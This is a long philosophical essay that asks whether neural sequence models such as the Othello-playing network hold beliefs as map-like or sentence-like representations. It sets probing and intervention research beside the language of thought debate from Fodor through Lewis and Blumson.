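# Map-like world-state representations in sequence models and the language of thought

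## What it means to ask about the format of a belief

A belief has a content, such as that the shop is shut, which can be true or false. It also has a format, which is the structure of the inner state that carries the belief. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what this format is. The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking operates on inner symbols that combine as words do in sentences. A rival view holds that beliefs are more like maps. The dispute began with human and animal minds, but artificial neural networks have added a new kind of evidence, because researchers can record and change any number inside a network.

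The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the network was given no information that the symbols named squares or that a board existed. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained a much smaller program to predict what was on each square from the numbers inside the network, and it did so with high accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models also learn the board layout.

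We can ask whether the network believes, in the middle of a game, that square C4 is occupied. If it holds that information, we can also ask whether it holds it as a spot on something like a picture of the board, as something like the sentence "C4 is occupied", or in some other way. Researchers sometimes write as though the first question were settled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes an experiment on the same network as an attempt to "make the model believe in an altered board state". "Believe" may turn out to be the right word, but using it requires an argument.

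### Content, vehicle and format

Suppose a visitor has to find the church in a small town. One friend writes three sentences for her: the station stands at the west end of Mill Street; Mill Street runs due east for 400 metres; from its east end, Church Street runs due north for 300 metres to the church. Another friend draws the two streets to scale on a card. If the church is actually to the south, both friends have made the same mistake, because the list and the card have the same content. Content is what a representation represents, and so the conditions under which it is correct. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, in this case ink on paper. Writing the same sentences in chalk on a wall would change the vehicle but not the content.

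Format is how the parts of a vehicle combine to fix its content, and which operations that makes available. The words in the list combine by grammar, while distances and angles between marks on the card stand for distances and angles between places. The difference matters when the visitor wants to know something neither friend mentioned, such as the straight-line distance from the station to the church. With the card, she lays a ruler between the two marks and reads off 500 metres. With the sentences, she has to notice that the streets meet at a right angle and apply Pythagoras's theorem.

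Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made this contrast precise in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). He calls two representations informationally equivalent if one could construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent only if a system can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of work. In his example, a rectangle is twice as long as it is wide. One line cuts it into two squares, a diagonal cuts it into two triangles, and the system must work out whether the two lines cross inside it. A system that holds the description as propositions must prove a theorem from the axioms of geometry. With coordinates it solves a pair of equations, and with a drawing it scans for the crossing. For Simon, defining a representation therefore means specifying both how it organises information and which fast, basic operations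 the system can perform on it.

A system's hardware therefore does not determine the format of its beliefs. Simon shows how a machine whose memory is only a row of numbered cells can hold an ordered list. Suppose item X is in cell 17, the number 25 is in cell 18 and item Y is in cell 25. If the machine has an operation that reads the number beside an item and jumps to that cell, Y comes directly after X in the list, although it is eight cells away. Someone who inspected the cells without knowing about the operation could not tell that they held a list. Similarly, the inner states of neural networks are all rows of numbers, and we cannot tell from that alone whether they hold maps, sentences or neither.

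People who study the inner workings of networks often fail to distinguish a representation's vehicle (the network state that does the representing) from its content (what that state represents). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to the word "feature", which sometimes means a component inside a network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Identifying the vehicle and identifying the content are separate research questions.

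A representation can also lack the structure that its content has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes an imaginary organism that enters one state, alpha, when P is true and another, beta, when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have no internal similarity, even though what beta represents includes what alpha represents. According to the encyclopedia's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Jerry Fodor, the hypothesis's main modern defender, insisted that it attributes parts to mental states themselves, in addition to any parts that their contents have. So even a long list of the complicated things a network represents would not establish that it has a language of thought.

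### Belief and what is believed

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not the believer is thinking about it. Here, a belief is a state that has correctness conditions and guides action. A visitor who wants to get to a church and believes it lies to the north will turn north. If the church lies to the south, her belief is false and she won't reach it that way.

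Philosophers disagree about how much belief depends on inner states. Representationalists think that believing something requires an inner representation of it in the right role, available for inference and for working out how to achieve goals. Dispositionalists think belief is a matter of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines without looking inside his head. On the dispositionalist view, no discovery about the format of a network's states could by itself show whether the network believes something.

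The content of a belief is a proposition, and there are two standard models of propositions. On the first, a proposition is a structured whole, so the proposition that square C4 is occupied has one part for the square and another for being occupied. On the second, a proposition is a set of possible situations, so this one is the set of all situations in which C4 is occupied.

If propositions have the structure of sentences, a map seems poorly suited to carry a belief. If they are sets of situations, a map can have a proposition as its content just as a sentence does, since it too is correct in some situations and incorrect in others. Chalmers (2025) takes roughly this view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that map-like states can be true or false and that their contents can be specified as sets of possible worlds or perhaps as spatial structures, so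 he counts them as "generalized propositional attitudes". Treating propositions as sets of situations removes an obstacle to the map view but doesn't support it, because the set model describes only content, and the visitor's three sentences also pick out a set of situations.

### Networks, probes and interventions

A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. It assigns a probability to each possible next item, given the items so far. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, in many small steps that each make the predictions slightly better.

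Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each item into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other items according to their relevance, and further processing follows. The network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next item. The vectors produced along the way are called activations. Li and colleagues' network has eight layers, and each activation contains 512 numbers. Chalmers suggests looking to activations for attitudes that are active at a given moment and to weights for standing ones, such as the belief about the capital of France that a person still holds while asleep. If the network represents the position in a particular Othello game, it must do so in the activations, because the weights stay fixed during the game.

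We can treat those 512 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of 512 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the activation extends along that direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties as directions of this kind.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes the procedure. The original model f maps an input x to a prediction, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g takes f_l(x) and predicts a property z, such as whether a square is black, white or empty. The researcher trains g on examples where z is known, without changing f, and then tests g on new examples.

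A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x now stands for the activation itself. The matrix W holds one direction for each possible answer. Multiplying W by x scores the activation along each direction, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). It multiplies the activation by W₂, sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step), and multiplies the result by W₁. The extra step lets it detect combinations that a single weighted sum cannot, such as "one of two features but not both".

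An intervention changes an activation partway through a computation, then lets the network continue. Li and colleagues adjusted activations step by step until their probe decoded a different board position. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a multiple α of a direction d to the activation x to get x′ = x + αd. If d represents "C4 is empty" and the network relies on it, the predicted moves should become the legal moves for a board with C4 empty. The Othello network's predictions do shift in this way.

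### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may succeed partly because of its own computation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, asks readers to suppose that the activations hold only a compressed copy of the move list. A powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to work out the board from that copy, and would then output positions that the network had never computed. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and measure how much worse it does. Belinkov reports that this gap tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. Another control is to probe an untrained network. Li and colleagues did this and still beat chance, since some information about the moves survives even random processing.

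A network can also encode information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on tasks for which a given property was irrelevant. Their probes still recovered the property well above chance, even when it was distributed as random noise. Networks with less capacity were less likely to encode irrelevant properties. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list what one can conclude from the presence of information as a matter that needs careful thought.

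A correlation does not even settle what a state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem of Fodor's. If a state occurs in the presence of dogs, but also of horses in poor light, the correlation does not determine whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. The same problem arises when a probe tests whether C4 is occupied. A disc never leaves an Othello board, so C4 is occupied exactly when "C4" appears earlier in the list of moves. A probe that detects one detects the other, so its success cannot show that the network represents a square at all. Colour is a better test, because it depends on captures as well as on which moves have appeared. Li and colleagues chose to probe for black, white and empty for the related reason that occupancy is too simple a function of the input.

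A probe reveals very little about format. In the Othello experiments, the researchers chose the 64 squares and the three labels, and they arranged the answers in a grid. A network that stored 64 unrelated facts would pass the same test as one whose states mirrored the layout of the board. In Simon's terms, the probe measures information, whereas format depends on what the system itself can readily do with that information. Success with a linear probe is somewhat more informative. The probe computes a weighted sum, which the network's later layers can also compute, so they can plausibly access the information. But this success doesn't show how the state for C4 relates to the state for its neighbour D4.

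### Use, format and belief

Three questions about such a state therefore need separate answers.

Whether a network uses a representation is a causal question, and interventions are the way to answer it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) require that a representation carry information about something and that altering it change the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given its supposed content. They cite work in which erasing information about singular and plural from a language model's activations made the model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

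*What is its format?* Evidence about how parts of the state combine, and what else changes when one part changes, would help answer this. Showing that the state is used does not answer it, because the visitor can reach the church with either the card or the sentences.

A system must use a representation for it to count as a belief, but use seems not to be enough. Chalmers's example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature and acts on it, yet may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Millière and Buckner add that probes and interventions together do not establish that a state can be wrong about anything. Showing that requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, which philosophers usually base on the history of selection or training that produced it. Defenders of the language of thought and defenders of maps disagree about whether a belief must also have a particular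 format, and a dispositionalist would say that it need not.

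## The language of thought and the argument from systematicity

According to the language of thought hypothesis, someone who believes that the shop is shut has an inner sentence that means that the shop is shut. In Fodor's formula, a person believes that p if and only if there is a mental representation S that means that p and the person stands in a certain psychological relation to S. Philosophers often describe this relation as having S in one's "belief box". The box stands for a role that a sentence plays, which is to serve as a premise in reasoning and work together with desires to produce actions. If the sentence about the shop were in the "desire box" instead, the person would want the shop to be shut.

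Inner sentences, like spoken ones, have constituents. In "The shop is shut and the street is empty", "the shop is shut" is a constituent, but "shut and the street" is not, because it has no meaning of its own. A code is compositional if the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its constituents and on their arrangement. This is why "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differ in meaning although they contain the same words. On Fodor's view, constituents are literal parts of a complex representation, so they occur in the mind whenever it does.

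Thinking then consists of operations that respond to the structure of these sentences. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn give the example "John went to the store and Mary went to the store". This sentence entails "Mary went to the store", which is also one of its constituents. A mechanism that responds only to a sentence's form, and not to what it is about, can therefore infer either side of any "and" sentence without ever going from a true premise to a false conclusion. Fodor thought this explained how a physical system could be rational.

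The hypothesis does not require an inner sentence for everything we might say a system believes. Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor with the case of a chess program that, according to a rival program's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program states such a rule. Fodor replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that only states that act as causes in a train of thought need explicit representations. The chess program represents positions explicitly and works from them, while its tendency to move its queen early is a product of how it operates. Likewise, if the Othello network reasons from the state of the board, Fodor's view requires it to represent the board, but does not require it to represent the rule that a legal move must trap an opposing disc.

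### A weak claim and a strong claim

Philosophers use the name "language of thought" for two claims. The weak claim is that beliefs and other attitudes are relations to compositional inner representations. The strong claim adds that some of these representations are structured like sentences in logic, with names, predicates, and counterparts of "not", "and", "or", "if", "some" and "all".

Many non-linguistic views of thought satisfy the weak claim, or nearly do. The British empiricists thought of ideas as something like images, and held that simple ideas combine into complex ones whose content depends on the parts. Diagrams and maps also have parts whose arrangement matters, so someone who thinks that beliefs are maps can accept a compositional inner code. The strong claim is harder for them to accept, because it isn't obvious what map could express "if Domingo does not sing, then either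 Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled".

Evidence that a neural network combines reusable parts supports the weak claim but does not show that the parts combine as they do in a sentence. The strong claim does not require all thinking to be sentence-like, and Fodor allowed for mental images alongside inner sentences.

### The argument from productivity and systematicity

Fodor's best-known arguments start from two features of human thought. The first is productivity. A person who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on without any obvious limit. People have finite brains and finitely many concepts, so something must let them build new thoughts from the concepts they already have. Rules that combine symbols and can apply to their own results would do this.

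Systematicity is the way the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain related thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But this ability does not guarantee being able to think that whales are mammals. The connection between the first two thoughts is easy to explain if the thought that John loves Mary is an inner sentence with the parts "John", "loves" and "Mary", because the thinker already has all the parts needed to think that Mary loves John and only has to arrange them differently.

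With its supporting steps removed, the argument runs:

1. Human thought is productive and systematic, and this is a psychological law, not a coincidence.
2. An adequate theory of cognition must explain why it is a law.
3. A compositional inner code explains it, and no rival explanation does.
4. So human thinking uses a compositional inner code.

Critics have attacked the first premise in different ways. Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so productivity is a claim about what people could think with unlimited time and memory. A critic can treat that as a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation. Systematicity avoids this problem because it concerns thoughts that people actually have. However, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, the evidence for it comes mainly from introspection and from the sentences people produce and understand. Neither source is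 available for infants or animals. For them, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued instead that a creature able to learn that a stands in some relation to b can also learn that b stands in that relation to a. Dennett and others think defenders of the argument exaggerate how systematic thought is.

Other critics reject the third premise. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick proposed that evolution explains systematicity without structured representations. Terence Horgan and John Tienson similarly stressed that survival depends on keeping track of objects whose properties constantly change. These proposals may explain why evolution would favour systematic minds, but they leave open what inside an animal makes it systematic. One candidate is a compositional code, and another is a map, since its markers can also swap places.

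Even if all the premises are true, the argument supports only the weak claim. A mind that can think both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" needs reusable parts and a way to arrange them, but it does not need a symbol for "not" or "or". Fodor and Pylyshyn had a related argument that comes closer to supporting the strong claim. Someone who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can draw the same kind of conclusion from any other "and" sentence. A single operation that works on every "and" sentence would explain this, and it would need something in each representation that functions as "and".

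### The dilemma for neural networks

In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple, linked units. They agreed with connectionists that such networks represent things, but objected that these representations had no constituents and were related only causally, by one unit exciting or inhibiting another.

Connectionists sometimes replied that a concept in a network does have parts, because it is a pattern over many small features. The pattern for "cup" might include the feature "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this confuses two relations. "Has a handle" may be part of the definition of "cup", but it is not part of the word "cup" in the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

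They then considered a network that represents whole thoughts as sets of features. The belief that John loves Mary could be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. If the network also believes that Bill hates Sally, it adds {Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. But the combined set doesn't show whether Mary is loved or hated, so it would be the same if the network believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary.

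One could repair this with more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". The network would then need roughly as many basic features as there are sentences in a language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many grammatical twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The alternative is to build the features out of recombinable parts, which reintroduces constituents. A small domain doesn't force this choice. Othello needs only 192 features, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, so a network could represent any position as a set of active features, the method that fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally".

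A network without compositional representations does not explain why thought is systematic. If a network has them, and its operations respond to their structure, then it implements a language of thought and is no alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection was that a network's design does not by itself explain systematicity, not that networks cannot be systematic. An engineer can build a network that can represent that John loves Mary only if it can also represent that Mary loves John, but can just as easily build one with only the first ability, whereas every human mind has both.

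Symbols probably don't do much better by this standard. A programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may appear only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. The resulting language would be compositional but could not express that Mary loves John. To guarantee systematicity, the defender of symbols must also assume that the grammar has no such restrictions, and a connectionist may ask to make a similar assumption about how networks learn.

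Some connectionists accept that networks implement symbol systems. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this is the best use for networks. Others, including Chalmers, Paul Smolensky and Tim van Gelder, argued that a network can have a different kind of compositional structure. It can represent a whole thought as a single pattern from which further computation can recover the constituents, although they are not literal parts of the pattern. Smolensky's tensor products are one way to build such patterns. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that constituents of this kind could not explain systematic inference, because an operation can respond only to parts that are actually present. Chalmers, and later Lars Niklasson and van Gelder, held that networks can perform structure-sensitive operations on such patterns without first extracting the constituents.

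Murat Aydede concluded instead that if a network's operations respond to constituents, the network may have a language of thought whether or not the constituents sit side by side like words on a page. This seems right for trained networks. If so, we can learn little about any particular network from the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking whether an architecture could explain a law about human minds. For a trained network, we can ask what kind of representations it acquired, and the answer may differ between two networks with the same architecture.

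### Six properties of a language of thought

We need a more detailed description of sentence-like representations to look for them. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) describes the format by six properties. It leaves out bare compositionality because maps arguably have it too.

- Discrete constituents. We can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" as it was. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.
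- Role-filler independence. A role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same whatever its role. "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and both sentences have the role of the one who loves.
- Predicate-argument structure. A predicate applies to an argument to give something true or false, as "smokes" applies to "John". This is a condition on the vehicle. A single unit in a network could mean that John smokes without having any part that means John.
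- Logical operators. These are symbols such as "not", "or" and "if". A picture of an empty park can do some of the work of "there is no rabbit in the park", but no part of the picture means "not".
- Inferential promiscuity. The system can use the representation in inference automatically and without the help of a natural language. Someone who thinks that the coffee has run out, and that if it has run out they should stop at the shop, goes on to think that they should stop at the shop.
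- Abstract conceptual content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general and leave their shape and colour open, which a picture of a bottle cannot easily do.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the six properties as a cluster. A system can have some and lack others, but finding one should make finding the rest more likely. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, suggest that one mind may contain several languages of thought. Human vision, for example, may have predicates and arguments but few or no logical operators.

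Some of the clustering is true by definition. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually count something as predicate-argument structure only if it also has discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so finding those three together is unsurprising. Logical operators also require those last two properties, since "not" has to be a separate symbol that stays the same whatever it negates. But they do not require predicate-argument structure, since a mind could in principle join two maps with "or" even if neither map had sentence-like structure inside it. Finding operators and predicate-argument structure together is therefore more informative.

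### Evidence from vision and reasoning

When people watch several moving objects, their visual system keeps a record of each one, called an object file, which stores some of the object's features. People forget an object's colour and its orientation independently, and they can forget whether a book was open or closed while remembering its colour. If an object file were like a picture, we would expect its features to fade together. People also recall one object's feature as belonging to another. These effects persist when participants repeat words aloud, which is meant to keep them from naming what they see. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take the effects as evidence of discrete constituents and role-filler independence in a system that does not depend on natural language.

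The philosophers Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object that this makes the properties too easy to find, since almost any error in matching features to objects would count. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum answer that the timing of the error matters. The visual system might detect red and square separately, match them wrongly, and then store the result as a single picture. But the swaps they cite happen after the system has stored the features in object files, so the features must still be separable there. They add that the evidence could have turned out differently, since researchers once thought that visual memory stored each object's features as a unit. This answers the charge that the test is trivial. But object files support only part of the cluster because, as far as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues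 know, nobody has looked for logical operators in them.

The evidence for logical operators in animals comes largely from experiments with cups. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows the animal that one cup is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, then choose the other cup. They may have reasoned "A or B; not A; so B", or they may have thought only "maybe A" and "maybe B" and dropped the first when they saw that A was empty.

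To separate these explanations, the psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey used four cups in two pairs, with one reward hidden in each pair. The experimenter shows that one cup is empty. An animal that thinks only "maybe" of each cup has no reason to prefer any of the other three, so it should choose the empty cup's partner a third of the time. An animal that represents "A or B" can tell that the partner must hold a reward. Two-and-a-half-year-old children fail this test, while three- and five-year-olds pass it. An African grey parrot named Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial, and olive baboons had moderate success.

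Carey doubts that young children and baboons use "or" and "not" here. She proposes that they imagine one possible location at a time and treat it as a fact. This would explain why young children in a similar three-cup test choose the certain cup only about half the time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that Griffin did much better than that, and that chimpanzees can keep two possibilities in mind. In the chimpanzee experiment, food was in one of two boxes, and pulling only one rope put the other box out of reach. Chimpanzees usually pulled both ropes when the boxes were opaque and only one when they could see the food. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite a simpler test in which three-year-olds chose between a machine that might give them the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. They chose correctly about 90 percent of the time.

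The chimpanzee result counts against the idea that the animals imagine only one location at a time, but it does not show that they have a symbol for "or". An animal that held two pictures in mind, one for each location, would also pull both ropes. Griffin's result is better evidence, though it comes from a single parrot. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers disagree about whether human infants' thought contains negation by 12 months or only from about 17 to 19 months.

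Evidence from adults is less open to this doubt. The argument "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. People take longer to judge a conclusion false when it follows from the premises than when it doesn't, even if the experimenter tells them to ignore the logic and judge only whether the conclusion is believable. The effect persists when they do another demanding task at the same time. Adults therefore seem to respond to logical form automatically. This supports the strong claim for some human reasoning, but since all these people also speak a language, it cannot show that logical thought came before language.

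### Brains, networks and the present debate

The Open Encyclopedia describes the language of thought as a "working hypothesis", which its defenders now compare with rivals case by case. Few of them still argue that it is the only possible account of thought. In a recent challenge based on how the brain works, *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) separates the idea that some mental representations are language-like from Fodor's further assumption that the mind processes them as a digital computer does. A digital code uses a finite set of discrete states that the system can reliably tell apart and string together in order. Piccinini argues that the brain does not work this way, since neural signals are typically graded, and concludes that the evidence rules out Fodor's version. He thinks a narrower version survives, in which some human neural representations are closely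 tied to natural language and share some of its structure but are not digital. If he is right that language-like representations are this limited, the cup experiments with parrots and baboons need another explanation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to evidence of this sort was that units that are not themselves symbols can make up a system that works on symbols, just as the continuous voltages in a computer chip make up its ones and zeros. That is possible in principle, but whether the brain does it is an empirical question, and Piccinini is right that neuroscience bears on it.

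His distinction also applies to artificial networks. A language-like representation need not be digital, so the graded numbers in a transformer's activations do not rule out a sentence-like code. Chalmers, commenting on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, makes the related point that the units on which a system computes may be smaller than the units that have meaning. A transformer's basic operations add and multiply single numbers, while its representation of John might be a pattern across hundreds of them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that if the system combines and separates such patterns, it is computing with symbols, whatever the underlying arithmetic.

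They are less sure what it would mean for a network to have all six properties. If a language of thought consists in having these properties, the network would have one. But the properties might instead be symptoms of some deeper mechanism, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues tentatively assume. A network could then have all six properties without having the mechanism, which nobody has yet identified.

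## Belief as a map

The main rival to the language of thought hypothesis replaces the store of inner sentences with one large, structured representation of the world. This representation works like a map, in that relations among its markers stand for relations among the things marked. For example, drawing ten towns to scale as ten dots also fixes the distance and direction between each of the 45 pairs. On this view, what we call a person's beliefs are the many propositions that one could read off such a map.

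### From Ramsey to Lewis

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that a belief "of the primary sort" is "a map of neighbouring space by which ...". The line comes from *General Propositions and Causality*, which he wrote in 1929 and which appeared posthumously in his *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931).

Ramsey distinguished "Everyone in Cambridge voted" from "All men are mortal". The first sums up a limited number of facts about one town, which a map could in principle include, but the second has no limit. If we extended a map to infinity, Ramsey argued, we could no longer steer by it, because our journey would be over before we needed its remoter parts. He concluded that a belief like "All men are mortal" is a rule for judging new cases: if I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal.

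The philosopher David Armstrong kept this division. In the conclusion of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he says that beliefs about particular matters of fact are structures in the mind that "map" reality, including the believer's own mind. General beliefs, he says, are dispositions to extend the map, as brittleness is a disposition to break. Someone who believes that arsenic is poisonous will mark a jar as dangerous on the map when they learn that it contains arsenic. So neither Ramsey nor Armstrong held that every belief is part of a map.

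David Lewis made the contrast with sentences more exact in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). He imagines a piece of paper that carries the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne), and asks whether we could tear off a scrap with exactly that content. If writing covers the paper, perhaps we could, because "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" may be one of the sentences. If the paper is a map, we could not, because any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy also shows that the two suburbs touch, that a street runs along the border, and something about their size and shape.

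If the mind is like the map, Lewis concludes, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", like "the blues" or "the mumps". No scrap of the map is just big enough for something to be definitely true according to it. We could still call each proposition that is true according to the map "one belief", but Lewis denies that one belief in this sense could be a cause. If a visitor turns left because she believes that the church is to the north, the cause is a whole system according to which, among other things, the church is to the north. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind like this would have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Lewis thought it would. He did not claim to know that our minds are like maps, only that our everyday understanding of belief leaves this open.

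In *Lewis's Strawman*, Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence (2002) argue that thoughts, like sentences, can have single contents. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" conveys nothing about the size of either city. Because understanding a sentence generally involves having a thought with the same content, they conclude that some thought must have just that content too.

A defender of maps could answer that understanding the sentence means being able to tell which maps fit it, and that this ability doesn't require a separate inner item for each sentence. But suppose someone learns that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles and nothing else about where the cities are. A single map has to put them a particular distance apart, so the person must either guess the distance or somehow hold several maps at once.

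Margolis and Laurence also ask how a map could represent complicated beliefs, such as the belief that sugar would dissolve if you put it in this coffee. Ramsey and Armstrong could treat this as a rule or disposition. Another example is the belief that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win. A map might contain a smaller map of the world according to Sam, with further maps inside that, but something would have to label one map as a belief and another as a hope, and the layout explains less as the map needs more of these labels.

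### How a map explains systematicity and productivity

In *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996), David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson used the map view to object to Fodor's argument. Blumson sets out their objection in *Mental Maps* and replies to it.

Anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy can also understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood. The map has a marker for each suburb, and each marker keeps its meaning when it moves. So a thinker who can put either marker in either place can also think the reversed thought. This explains systematicity without inner nouns or verbs. It assumes that nothing ties a marker to one place, just as the explanation in terms of sentences assumes a grammar without such restrictions.

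"John loves Mary" is harder to map, because love is not a spatial relation. A map could use an arrow from John's marker to Mary's, and reversing the arrow would give the thought that Mary loves John. Blumson expects that if thoughts resemble what they represent, the resemblance will be too abstract to restrict what thoughts can be about. That would let the map view cover more of human thought but make the comparison with ordinary maps less informative.

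Maps are also productive, since people can understand an unlimited number of maps that they have never seen. Blumson finds two sources of this ability. The first is scale, since even with only two markers, every change in the distance between them gives a map with a different content. The second is a rule that applies to its own results, as in "John's daughter's daughter". On a map with contour lines, each line stands for a height a fixed interval above or below its neighbour's. A reader who knows the height of one line and which way the ground slopes can work out the height of the next, and use each result to find the one after it. Both sources involve the same idealisation as productivity in language, since no brain can distinguish infinitely many distances.

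Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also point out that a map has no preferred set of basic units. We could cut it into jigsaw pieces in many ways, and none would have a special claim to give all and only the smallest pieces that can be true or false. A text does seem to have such pieces. "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" is one, because its parts are words and phrases, which are not true or false by themselves.

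This looks like a problem for anyone who thinks the content of a map depends on the contents of its parts. The content of the world map would depend on maps of the two hemispheres, their contents on maps of smaller regions, and so on without end. Blumson replies that the explanation can start with parts of medium size. In the contour example it starts with whole lines, even though each line has smaller parts.

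Critics may object that this starting point is arbitrary. Blumson answers with a test from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Ten names and ten predicates make 100 simple sentences. A person might understand them through 100 separate abilities or through 20, one for each word. We can find out which by seeing which sentences she starts or stops understanding together. If learning one new name allows her to understand ten new sentences, that is evidence that she has an ability for each word. We could test a map-reader in the same way, by teaching her one new symbol and checking whether she then understands it wherever it appears.

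### What this does to Fodor's argument

Fodor's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so if maps explain systematicity and productivity as well as sentences do, the argument gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson draw this conclusion.

Blumson disagrees because he thinks that maps and sentences offer the same explanation. Both have parts that can recur in other representations and that combine by rules. Fodor once summed up the language of thought as the claim that some mental formulas have others as parts, and that the same parts can occur in many formulas. Blumson points out that maps meet this description. A map of Sydney is part of a map of Australia, and the same map could be part of a map of Asia drawn by someone who was mistaken about where Sydney is. He concludes that discovering that we think in maps would not undermine Fodor's argument.

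The disagreement is largely about what "the language of thought" means. The weak claim is that thought uses some compositional inner code. Maps are an instance of such a code, so the argument from systematicity and productivity still supports this claim. The strong claim adds that the code has sentence-like structure, and systematicity and productivity do not support that over maps. Elisabeth Camp resists the label even for the weak claim. In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), she asks whether thought could occur in maps and rejects the assumption that every system of discrete parts with systematic rules of combination is a language. In her view, maps also combine their parts differently from sentences, by mirroring the layout of what they represent. Blumson denies that this makes their compositionality different in kind.

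In either case, a defender of inner sentences has to find something that sentences explain and maps do not, and the usual candidate is reasoning. José Luis Bermúdez and Michael Devitt have both argued that sentences, unlike maps, stand in inferential relations. A sentence of the form "P and Q" entails P and entails Q, but it is less obvious what could follow from a map. If nothing could, a creature that thought only in maps could have information about the world but could not reason from it.

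### Drawing conclusions from maps

The philosopher Mariela Aguilera argues that inference doesn't require a language and that certain kinds of map can support it. Suppose the visitor looking for the church has two cards, one showing the station and the market, the other showing the market and the church. Both have the same scale, with north at the top. If she lays one over the other so that the market marks line up, she can see which way the church lies from the station, which neither card shows on its own. If both cards are accurate, the combination must be accurate too.

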